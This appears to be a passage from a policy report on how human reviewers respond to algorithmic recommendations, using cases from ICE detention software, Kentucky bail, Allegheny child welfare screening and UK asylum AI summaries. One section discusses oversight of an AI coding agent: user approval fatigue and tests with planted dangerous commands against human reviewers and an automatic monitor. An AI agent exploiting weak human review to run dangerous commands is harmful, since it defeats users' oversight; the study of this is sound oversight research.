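These before-and-after figures show that decisions changed dramatically. They are a poor measure of what the 2017 software change did, because they treat four and a half years as one period. Koulish and Evans's yearly figures for New York, which cover only people the law allowed ICE to release, show when the fall happened:

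| Year | Released | Bond set | Detained without bond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 19% | 22% | 60% |
| 2014 | 26% | 14% | 60% |
| 2015 | 6% | 2% | 92% |
| 2016 | 5% | 0% | 94% |
| 2017 | 2% | 0% | 97% |
| 2018 | 2% | 0% | 98% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding and small inconsistencies in the published counts.)

Most of the fall came in 2015, under a different president and after the first software change. Officials set 559 bonds in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016, although the law allowed them to set bonds throughout. New enforcement priorities had also changed whom ICE arrested, and the number of cases halved between 2014 and 2015. A different mix of people could explain some of the drop, but is unlikely to explain why officials set only one bond in about 1,500 cases. Either officials stopped using an option once the software stopped suggesting it, or managers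 told them to stop and the software change was part of the same instruction.

Immigration enforcement also changed in 2017. In February, the Secretary of Homeland Security told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of criminal history. ICE began arresting more people without criminal records, as the plaintiffs stressed in their complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (NYCLU, 2020). The best-known national figure comes from a 2018 Reuters report, quoted in the complaint, which found that the number of people with no criminal history whom ICE booked into detention had tripled in a year, to more than 43,000 in 2017. That figure is hard to interpret because the extra arrests would have raised it even if the software had stayed the same.

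However, wider arrests can't explain the lower release rate in New York. If anything, they should have raised it, since more of the people arrested had clean records. When ICE argued that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges, Hellerstein similarly noted that ICE had not claimed this share rose around 2017, and that the evidence before him suggested the opposite.

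### Isolating the effect of the software

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) separates the effect of the software change from the effects of that year's other events. Hausman, who had been the plaintiffs' expert in New York, uses regression discontinuity in time, which compares cases just before 5 June 2017 with cases just after. The president, the arrest policy and the officers were practically the same on both sides of that date, so a sudden jump in decisions most likely came from the software.

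Releases, with or without a bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers departed from detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the software now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who proposed release against the recommendation.

This is probably the clearest evidence from a live system that a recommendation can change outcomes while everyone's formal authority stays the same. However, ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds that day, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores. The method also cannot show why officers complied. Some may have trusted the software, while others may have understood the missing option as an order from management. Hausman describes the change as a policy decision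 that ICE carried out through its software, and suggests that officers followed it so closely because they lack a judge's independence.

The reviewers also influenced the software. Koulish and Evans report that in New York, the share of recommendations that supervisors rejected for people rated a low risk to public safety rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, before ICE removed the release option. Supervisors were already detaining people whom the software recommended releasing, and the June version brought the recommendations into line with that practice. Rejections then fell quickly.

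ICE had changed the algorithm before, in 2014. It judged the software partly by how often its staff rejected the recommendations. According to department figures reported by Boing Boing (2018), they did so in nearly 22% of decisions in the first year and 7.6% after the 2014 change. An agency can reduce such disagreement by persuading its officials or by changing the software to match their decisions. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo examined 1.4 million cases and 19 versions of the algorithm and concluded that the software and the officers' preferences adapted to each other.

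Supervisors' preferences helped shape the default, which then extended those preferences to officers who might have decided differently. The claim that control lies with whoever sets the default is therefore only partly right in this case. The sudden drop that Hausman found implies that many people would have been released if ICE had not changed the software, even though the agency was already inclined to detain.

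Hellerstein's order barred the New York office from being stricter than it was before 6 June 2017. By then, the software had not recommended a bond for more than two years, and the office was already detaining over 90% of the people it could have released. The case ended in a settlement that secured an individual assessment for everyone the office arrests, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*. In March 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the office had released one person and set no bonds between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). It is unclear whether the software contributed to this.

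### Kentucky's lenient default

Kentucky changed its default in the opposite direction with a 2011 law that required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still demand money but had to give a reason, according to Albright's slides for *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019).

Kentucky is a useful place to study recommendations because it introduced them without changing how it calculated scores. The state had used the scores since 1976, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains. In 2011 it added a recommendation against money bail for defendants who scored below a cut-off.

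Albright uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing defendants below the cut-off with those above it, before and after June 2011. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of defendants released without money bail rose from 30% to 50% below the cut-off and from 10% to 15% above it. Something other than the recommendation, such as fuller jails, presumably caused the 5-point rise in the higher-risk group. Subtracting those 5 points from the 20-point rise in the lower-risk group leaves 15 points as the effect of the recommendation. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the recommendation.

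McLaughlin and Spiess's model separates two reasons for following a recommendation, and the design also tests these. If judges respond only to information, the new recommendation should have had no effect, because the score contained the same information as before. If they also respond to the personal consequences of a mistake, more low-risk defendants should have avoided money bail. Albright found that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 50%, and argues that it gave judges "cover".

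The recommendation was introduced together with a statutory default and a duty to justify departures, and all three applied to the same defendants. A judge who stopped requiring money bail may have wanted protection from blame, felt bound by the new law, or wanted to avoid writing a reason. Albright's comparison measures the combined effect of these motives, so it is good evidence about defaults in general but weaker evidence about an on-screen recommendation that no law supports.

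Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) gives a much less favorable account of the same reform. It uses more than a million criminal cases to examine how bail and its results changed across the state after the law took effect. Bail-setting changed significantly, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016.

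Stevenson's approach has no comparison group unaffected by the law, so another change in 2011 could in principle account for part of the jump. But it does measure the effect on the whole system over several years, which Albright's approach is not designed to do.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Albright studies the terms that judges set, while Stevenson also counts who left jail. Some defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway, so the new default saved them money but did not change whether they were released. The 50% is also a relative increase, so from a starting rate of 20% it would mean a rise of 10 percentage points.

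Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac calculated for the American Constitution Society (2018) that if judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points, from 63% to 100%. It actually rose by 4 points, to 67%, about a ninth of the increase that full compliance would have produced. This shortfall counts against the view that a default dictates what reviewers do.

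Albright also found that judges departed from lenient default recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

Two differences may explain why Kentucky's default faded while New York's detention rate stayed at 97% or more. Judges have no supervisor who reviews each bail decision and can overrule it, so old habits could return. Judges who followed Kentucky's default also risked a bad outcome that the public would notice, whereas ICE officers who followed theirs were protected from that risk. The ICE data suggest that this second difference matters. While the software could still recommend release, the same officers rejected well over half of its recommendations to release but virtually none of its recommendations to detain. Reviewers seem most likely to keep following a default when it favours the outcome for which they are least likely to be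 blamed.

### When only a rejection needs an explanation

The British Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what immigration enforcement staff should consider doing next. The department told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that IPIC does this by applying rules that include or exclude certain conditions. Officials reportedly have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one.

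Suppose an official gets 60 recommendations a day and needs five minutes to read each file, so reading takes five hours. They disagree with 12 recommendations, and each rejection requires an explanation that takes ten minutes to write. Rejecting all 12 adds two hours to the day. Accepting the doubtful ones adds no time, and nobody will ask why they were accepted. This extra time is the same kind of burden on overrides as in the deduction example. The official will probably still reject recommendations that are plainly wrong, so the extra work mainly affects cases where they are unsure.

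Asking for explanations is still useful because managers can learn from them where the rules go wrong. It also discourages officials from rejecting sound advice out of prejudice, as some professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment seem to have done. Requiring a short reason for every decision would keep these benefits but take more time overall.

The ICE figures suggest that a duty to explain constrains reviewers less than it appears to when they strongly prefer another outcome. Officers had to give reasons for rejecting release recommendations too, and they still rejected most of them. The size of the effect in IPIC is unknown, and measuring it would require acceptance rates from staff with and without the duty.

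Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) asks the regulator to examine IPIC and a tool for reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. According to Computer Weekly, the group claims the Home Office's use of the tools breaches privacy law.

### Can a software setting be a rule?

ICE removed a recommendation, but software can also restrict how an official reasons towards a decision. Examiners who first decide whether someone qualifies for US disability benefits must use the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how eCAT takes examiners through a five-step test set by regulation, using a series of screens with required fields. The steps come in a fixed order, and the options on the screen depend on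 the stage. eCAT then uses the answers to produce a standard document explaining the decision, which becomes a key part of the record that administrative judges and federal courts later review.

With version 9.0, the agency changed the eCAT software so that examiners could not "inadvertently" use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. It did not change the text of the regulation. Medical-vocational rules link a person's age, education, work experience and remaining capacity for work to a finding on disability.

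US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt one that binds people. Courts look at whether a measure is binding in practice as well as in its wording. Talbert argues that a software setting can meet this standard if three conditions hold:

- officials must use the software in decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other protected interests;
- its design limits lines of reasoning that the law permits, across all cases;
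- the results go into the official record that courts review.

The argument depends mostly on the third condition. If an examiner considers a line of reasoning and rejects it, the document can record the rejection and a claimant can challenge it. But if eCAT never offers that reasoning, the document contains no trace of it, and a court has no reason to ask why. Bachrach and Baratz described a similar process, nondecision-making, which keeps a matter from coming up.

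The agency would probably answer that eCAT only organises individual decisions and enforces existing law. The five steps come from a published regulation, and examiners who follow them in the same order are more likely to treat similar claims alike. US law also exempts rules of agency procedure from public comment. On this view, blocking Rule 204.00 is like a tax form that rejects an impossible date. The word "inadvertently" supports the agency's case because it implies that examiners were using the rule by mistake.

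Talbert replies that the restriction is fixed in advance, applies to everyone and leaves the examiner no way to adjust it. The same is true of software that correctly applies a fixed rule, so these features don't show whether the block took away a lawful option. It did so only if the law sometimes allowed an examiner to let Rule 204.00 direct a decision. In that case, the agency narrowed the law without consulting anyone. Agencies can be wrong about what the law allows, as the designers of the Dutch student grant system were about travel expenses. Talbert's case for eCAT also relies on the agency's description of the change, not on figures showing that more or fewer people received benefits.

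He considers ICE the stronger example because the agency "eliminated an outcome option outright". This is a slight overstatement, since ICE eliminated a recommendation and about 5% of decisions still ended in release. But there is evidence that outcomes changed at ICE, and none for eCAT. In *Velesaca*, the government argued only that ICE had no blanket policy of refusing release, not that such a policy would be lawful.

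Talbert wants agencies to disclose the design features that restrict officials' reasoning, and to consider public comment before making changes that substantially affect results. He does not ask them to publish source code. His test would exclude minor interface changes and threshold adjustments unless they altered the reasoning available to officials or materially affected the pattern of outcomes. An agency that moved a threshold would need to measure the effect to know whether the exclusion applied.

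## How often do reviewers overrule the system, and what does the rate show?

An override rate is the share of displayed recommendations that reviewers reject. The rates mentioned so far range from 7.6%, for ICE's software after its 2014 change, to 72%, for release recommendations in Utah. Neither figure shows whether the reviewers were right.

Researchers have measured how often reviewers in Allegheny County's child welfare office overrode two versions of the same tool. Their results include some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a system's mistakes.

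### Allegheny's default and its overrides

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate reports of child abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, county staff can choose whether to investigate. Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County have made this choice with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The current version estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years.

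*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which a caseworker gathers information and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor sees both the recommendation and the score, and makes the final decision.

In the tool's first version, a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal produced a "mandatory" label. Despite the name, staff could still close the report without an investigation if a supervisor agreed. In November 2018 the county introduced two protocols instead. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains how they work:

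- If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the default is to investigate.
- If the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are at least 7, the default is not to investigate.

In both cases the screen shows the protocol's name instead of the score. Supervisors can override either default, and the department says they do so "regularly".

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an override rate for the "mandatory" label. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, gives another. A Stanford evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), covers the newer protocols.

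| Default | Period | Cases counted | Overridden | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate ("mandatory" label) | Dec 2016 – Nov 2018 | All reports with the label | 39% | Allegheny County Department of Human Services |
| Investigate ("mandatory" label) | Aug 2016 – Dec 2017 | Labelled cases in which staff had a choice | 34% | *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* |
| Investigate (high-risk protocol) | Oct 2019 – Mar 2021 | 5,113, counting a child again for each new episode | 18% | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |
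| Do not investigate (low-risk protocol) | Oct 2019 – Mar 2021 | 1,741, counted the same way | 19% | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |

The rates in the first two rows differ by five percentage points, although they describe the same label in overlapping periods. An earlier study that the county cites found a rate of about a quarter. A published override rate therefore means little without the period it covers and a description of the cases counted.

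None of these rates suggests that supervisors approved everything. But an 18% override rate doesn't show how much the default changed decisions. To estimate that, it helps to know how often staff would have made a different decision from the default if they had never seen it.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that before the county had any tool, staff investigated 51% of the cases that the newer model would have placed under the high-risk protocol. Once the protocol existed, they investigated 82%. Disagreement with what became the default therefore fell from 49% to 18%. In the next category down, where staff saw a high score but investigation was not the default, the share investigated rose only from 52% to 53%.

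This contrast suggests that the default had much more influence than the score alone. But it is only a before-and-after comparison, and the later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2019, the county also started fully investigating most new reports about families it was already working with, instead of usually closing them. That change could explain part of the rise to 82%, but it should have raised the rate in the next category too, unless those families were heavily concentrated in the top category.

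Allegheny's supervisors could overrule the system and did so in almost one case in five, but setting the cut-off at 18 probably affected more decisions than their overrides did.

### Staff who noticed a software fault

During the tool's first months, a software fault made some database queries return zero instead of a person's history. Staff sometimes saw the wrong score as a result, though it was usually close to the right one. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared staff decisions with both the original and recalculated scores.

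Staff's decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When a case should have had the "mandatory" label, they were about as likely to investigate it whether the displayed score was high or low.

Staff were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the "mandatory" label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they were somewhat more likely to reject the label when it was wrong. Some of the investigations into wrongly labelled cases may have been justified for other reasons, since staff investigated about 45% of all cases.

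Allegheny's investigators decide whether a family needs services without seeing the score, so their decisions offer a check on those of the call staff. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the call staff had noticed real problems.

One weakness is that the recalculated scores could include information that emerged after the original decision, such as a change in who was suspected of harming the child. If an investigation produced that information, the staff who chose to investigate would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the database fault affected the scores much more than such changes did.

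They suggest that staff caught mistakes partly because they could still read the original records, and partly because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The second advantage may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced Allegheny workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions without them. An agency could therefore have good reviewers when it adopts a system and weaker ones ten years later, even if its rules stay the same.

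### Did staff reduce racial disparity?

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone. They first reported that staff cut the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated from 20 percentage points to 9. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The tool's decisions alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. The decisions staff made using the tool led to investigations of 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

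Staff seem to have done this by considering details that the score reflected only crudely. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a worker who thought that a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant to a family's current situation.

The size of the improvement depends on a threshold that the researchers had to choose. Their hypothetical automatic system investigates every child with a score of 15 or more, which is 58% of all children. Staff investigated just under half. If the system instead investigated only cases with the "mandatory" label, it would investigate 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, according to the corrected data, a gap of 11.7 points. The gap in staff decisions was still smaller, but by 4.6 points instead of 10.8.

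Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with an automatic system purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to work alone. They compare staff decisions made with the tool to those made before it existed, when reports about Black children were 11 points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, mostly among the high-risk cases where the default was to investigate. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

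Both findings could be true. Staff may partly offset disparities in the score, while a default for every family scoring above 18 may leave staff less room to treat families with the same score differently. If so, an override can either correct an unfair score or bring back the inconsistency the default was meant to remove.

The evidence that the tool narrowed the gap is less consistent than the county's 2024 summary suggests. In Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's unadjusted figures, the gap roughly doubled, from 6.7 to 13.5 points. When they adjusted for differences between the cases in the two periods, it narrowed from 5.0 to 3.4 points. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data for an earlier period, the gap hardly changed.

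### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Developers of AI agents have begun to publish similar figures. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before doing either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

At least three things could explain such a high approval rate. The commands may nearly all have been safe, as Anthropic thinks likely. If one command in 1,000 was dangerous, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99.9% of all commands. Users may instead have stopped reading the commands, a habit that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Or they may have noticed a problem but approved the command anyway because dealing with it would have interrupted their work.

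Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval, so they don't approve everything by habit. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, so the rate is a poor guide to how they review a request to run one command.

The 97% also excludes commands that users never saw. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had set rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. If the least careful users were the most likely to skip review in these ways, the published rate makes review look more careful than it was.

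Evidence from Allegheny gives some direct support to the third explanation, the burden of disagreeing. Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises interviews in which some call staff felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it. The Home Office's IPIC tool creates a similar burden if officials must explain themselves only when they reject its recommendations.

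### Why more overrides can mean more mistakes

A high rate can be just as misleading. ICE officers rejected well over half of the software's release recommendations, which mainly showed how strongly they preferred detention. Dane County's commissioner also rejected many recommendations, but the evidence suggests doing so was better than following them all.

Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Both override 100, so both have an override rate of 10%.

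| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 70 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 60 | 180 |

Without review, 100 decisions would have been wrong. The careful reviewer cuts this to 60, and the careless one, who picks cases at random, raises it to 180. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are correct. If one kind is much worse, as with leaving a child in danger, a reviewer may do more good than harm even when most of their overrides are unnecessary.

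This is hard to apply to real decisions because somebody has to establish which overrides were correct. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince followed 928 high-risk cases that staff closed without an investigation, although the default was to investigate. Courts removed the child within 180 days in 2.8% of these cases, compared with 9.3% of the high-risk cases that staff investigated. That difference suggests good judgement, but 36% of the closed cases led to another report within 180 days, close to the 40% among those investigated.

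Neither measure is conclusive. An investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, so children whose cases nobody investigates will have lower removal rates even if they are in equal danger, which is the selective labels problem again. Another report doesn't prove that anyone harmed the child.

Comparisons of accuracy can also reverse when the data are corrected. In Cheng and colleagues' first dataset, the tool alone appeared more accurate than staff using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. After the data were corrected, the staff appeared more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also note that staff weren't trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

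### How to test whether review is real

An agency can learn more by adding recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission request. The command existed only as text on the screen, so approving it did no harm.

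Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

These are the company's own figures, and it published them to support replacing most permission requests with the automatic check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. The study is still much better evidence about review than the 97% approval rate, because the right answer was known in every case.

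Planted errors can also mislead if an agency counts only the ones reviewers catch, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch them all. The agency needs to know how often the same reviewers reject sound recommendations too. It also needs plenty of test cases, since with 20 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 50% could easily be off by 20 points in either direction.

Allegheny's accidental software fault is valuable because planting errors in live child welfare decisions would be unethical. An agency could plant errors in closed files instead, though staff might be more careful if they recognised the exercise.

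In a blind second review, which needs no planted errors, a second person decides the same case without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If blind reviewers depart from the system in 20% of cases and ordinary reviewers in 3%, the difference suggests that the display of the recommendation, or the burden of overriding it, discourages ordinary reviewers from disagreeing. If both groups depart from it in 3%, the system may be right, or the two groups may share its mistakes. Outcome data can help detect shared mistakes.

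Allegheny's investigators provide a nearly blind check. They opened a case for services in 48% of the high-risk cases they investigated before the tool and in 51% under the high-risk protocol. The county was by then investigating a far larger share of high-risk cases, so the extra cases seem to have needed help about as often as those that staff used to choose themselves. This supports the default. It doesn't show whether staff were right to close the remaining 18% without an investigation, because no investigator visited those families. Investigating a small random sample of them would help to answer that.

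To find out whether reviewers accept the system's decisions out of deference or because overriding takes extra work, an agency could drop the extra paperwork for a randomly chosen group of reviewers. If that group overrides more often, the other reviewers had doubts they weren't acting on. The agency could also ask reviewers privately what they would have decided if both choices took the same effort.

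The best evidence on outcomes comes from giving only some staff access to a tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in which showing child welfare workers a risk score reduced the number of children who later went to hospital with injuries. The results suggested that the score let workers concentrate on other important details in the report. An agency that looked only at how often workers agreed with the score would have missed this benefit.

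### Minutes per case

Some claims about careful review can be checked with simple arithmetic:

minutes per case = reviewers × minutes each has available ÷ cases

Allegheny's intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day. If each supervisor had seven hours a day for this work, one supervisor handling 80 cases would have just over 5 minutes per case, and four sharing them would have 21. The county's actual staffing may differ.

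An average can hide how reviewers spend their time. Suppose a proper reading takes 15 minutes and a quick look takes 2. In 420 minutes, a lone supervisor with 80 cases could read 20 properly and glance at the other 60. If 8 of the 80 recommendations are wrong and a quick look never reveals an error, the supervisor will find about 2 of them by reading a random 20. Their override rate will be about 2.5%, even though 10% of the recommendations are wrong and the supervisor makes no mistakes on the files they read properly.

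Starting with the highest risk scores might find more errors, but mistakes at the low end would again go unnoticed.

Agents make the problem worse because they produce so many small decisions. Anthropic says that permission requests require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests would take an hour and 40 minutes. An organisation that expects developers to review every request carefully would have to set aside that much of each developer's day.

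## What changes when generative AI writes the summary or the reasons an official signs?

When reviewers don't have time to read everything carefully, an organisation can give them less to read. Generative AI can condense a 50-page interview to a page, or draft the reasons for a decision that an official then edits and signs. This text can push the decision towards one outcome even when the official sees no risk score or recommendation.

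### How a summary or draft can steer a decision

In an invented asylum claim, a woman tells her interviewer that the police in her country detained her twice. On page 31 of the transcript, she mentions that the second time, they kept asking where her brother was. On page 44, she says he organises for an opposition party. Refugee status depends on the reason for the persecution, and political opinion is a qualifying reason, so her claim may depend on those two remarks. A summary saying that local police detained her twice would be accurate but would omit the connection between the police's questions and her brother's politics.

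An official who checks that statement against the transcript will find nothing wrong with it. To notice what is missing, they would have to read the whole transcript and then compare it with the summary, which takes longer than working without a summary. Checking a summary therefore catches false statements much more easily than omissions. In Simon's terms, the summary supplies the official's factual premises, so the official can't question the ones it leaves out.

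If the software also drafts the decision, it sets the order of the argument. When a draft opens with a discrepancy between two dates the woman gave, she already seems unreliable by the time the official reads about the detentions. A different draft could open with the police's record of pressuring opposition families and mention the dates near the end. The official can correct every sentence in either draft without changing the order.

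Writing reasons is also a check on the decision itself. An official who is inclined to refuse has to explain how the evidence supports a refusal, and sometimes finds that it doesn't. A finished rationale removes that occasion for doubt. A language model can write a fluent case for either granting or refusing the same claim, so good reasons on file no longer show that anyone reasoned that way. Managers and judges who review the decision later rely on those reasons, which weakens their check too. (The eCAT software for disability claims also produces a standard explanation, but it builds it from the examiner's own answers.)

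A risk score may persuade an official to skip the file or to read it with suspicion, but it contains almost no facts, so anyone who has to write a decision must still open the file. A summary supplies enough facts to write the decision without opening anything else, even though the original transcript still exists. An official who has seen only a score knows that they haven't read the evidence, but after reading a clear summary they may feel that they have.

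### The asylum pilots

The British Home Office gives its asylum caseworkers two such tools. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat tool that finds and summarises the department's information about the countries people have fled. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools that ran between May and December 2024.

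| | ACS (interviews) | APS (country information) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Wanted to keep using it | 65% | 54% |
| Doubted its accuracy | 23% "not fully confident" | 5% "not confident" |

Six people (23%) lacked full confidence in the interview summaries. Only 42% of those surveyed thought the summaries contained the right amount of information, though 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly.

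The department's quality assessors also re-examined samples of signed decisions made with and without the tools. They upheld similar proportions of each and linked none of the faulty decisions to the interview summaries. This is direct evidence about the quality of signed decisions, but it offers little insight into what happens when a summary is wrong, because technical specialists had read every ACS summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete.

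The comparison was also small. The Home Office does not state how many decisions its assessors re-examined. Even if they had re-examined all 334 cases with ACS and all 95 without it, and about half had met the standard, the comparison would more likely than not have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. There were too few cases to test whether the effects differed for most nationalities. The caseworkers also logged their own times.

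The evaluators interviewed 11 users to find out whether people relied too much on ACS. None thought that the summary had influenced their decisions, but an official who never learned about the brother would give the same answer.

The designers also left out references showing where each fact appeared in the transcript, to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said this was why they saved little time. The lack of references also slows checking, which on Spatola's account makes over-reliance more likely. APS does give references, and its users have to open the full policy note before relying on it.

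As Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, the 23 minutes saved are minutes of reading the transcript, but caseworkers could have saved them by reading faster as well as by reading less. The saving was 32%, which implies that caseworkers spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without ACS and about 49 with it. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can read 50 pages in 49 minutes without skipping any, or skip 15 and read the rest at the old speed. The pilot could not distinguish between these, so Illingworth's harsher conclusion, that the saving exists only as far as the summary replaces the record, goes a little too far.

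### Use since the pilots

APS reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and ACS in April 2026. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026) object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that nobody requires caseworkers to check the AI text against its source. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read a transcript quickly, with the summary in mind, and never compare the two.

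Home Office specialists checked 203 of the new summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% at first review. They then reviewed 56 a second time and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the whole sample, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the specialists picked the summaries at random, the true failure rate at first review is probably between about 17% and 28%.

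Open Rights Group, the digital rights campaigners who obtained these figures, call them significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. But the two rates may not measure the same thing. The pilot excluded summaries with missing information. Illingworth quotes the department's later rule, under which a summary fails if specialists don't find it useful for getting oriented in the case or score it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone can't fail a summary, so the one without the brother could pass.

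Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* also complains that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. That share is an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. A small share can still give a decent estimate of the error rate, since precision depends mostly on the number checked. The more serious difference from the pilot is that nobody now screens each summary before a caseworker reads it. If 15% of summaries are unfit for use, caseworkers receive that 15% and have to spot the problems unaided.

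Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. With tens of thousands of claims in progress, seven reports suggest that caseworkers either miss most of the faults or don't report them, but the count, like a low override rate, can't show which. There is even less evidence about the policy search tool, because a minister confirmed in August that specialists had stopped testing it.

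The claimant is the person most likely to notice an omission, because she knows what she said. But the Home Office doesn't tell claimants that it has used AI on their cases or show them the summaries. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports an opinion by three barristers, commissioned by Open Rights Group, which wants the tools withdrawn. The barristers argue that both tools "funnel, filter and regurgitate important facts", and that fairness requires the department to give claimants the output. The published accounts of the dispute don't mention any court ruling on that argument.

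A Home Office spokesperson said that the tools only help caseworkers to navigate records and "do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The same article describes a case in July in which a British judge accused the department of citing an "AI hallucinated" document, one invented by software, when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child. A human decision had therefore apparently included a made-up source, though WIRED did not establish whether either tool was involved. The borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it chooses its inspections for next year.

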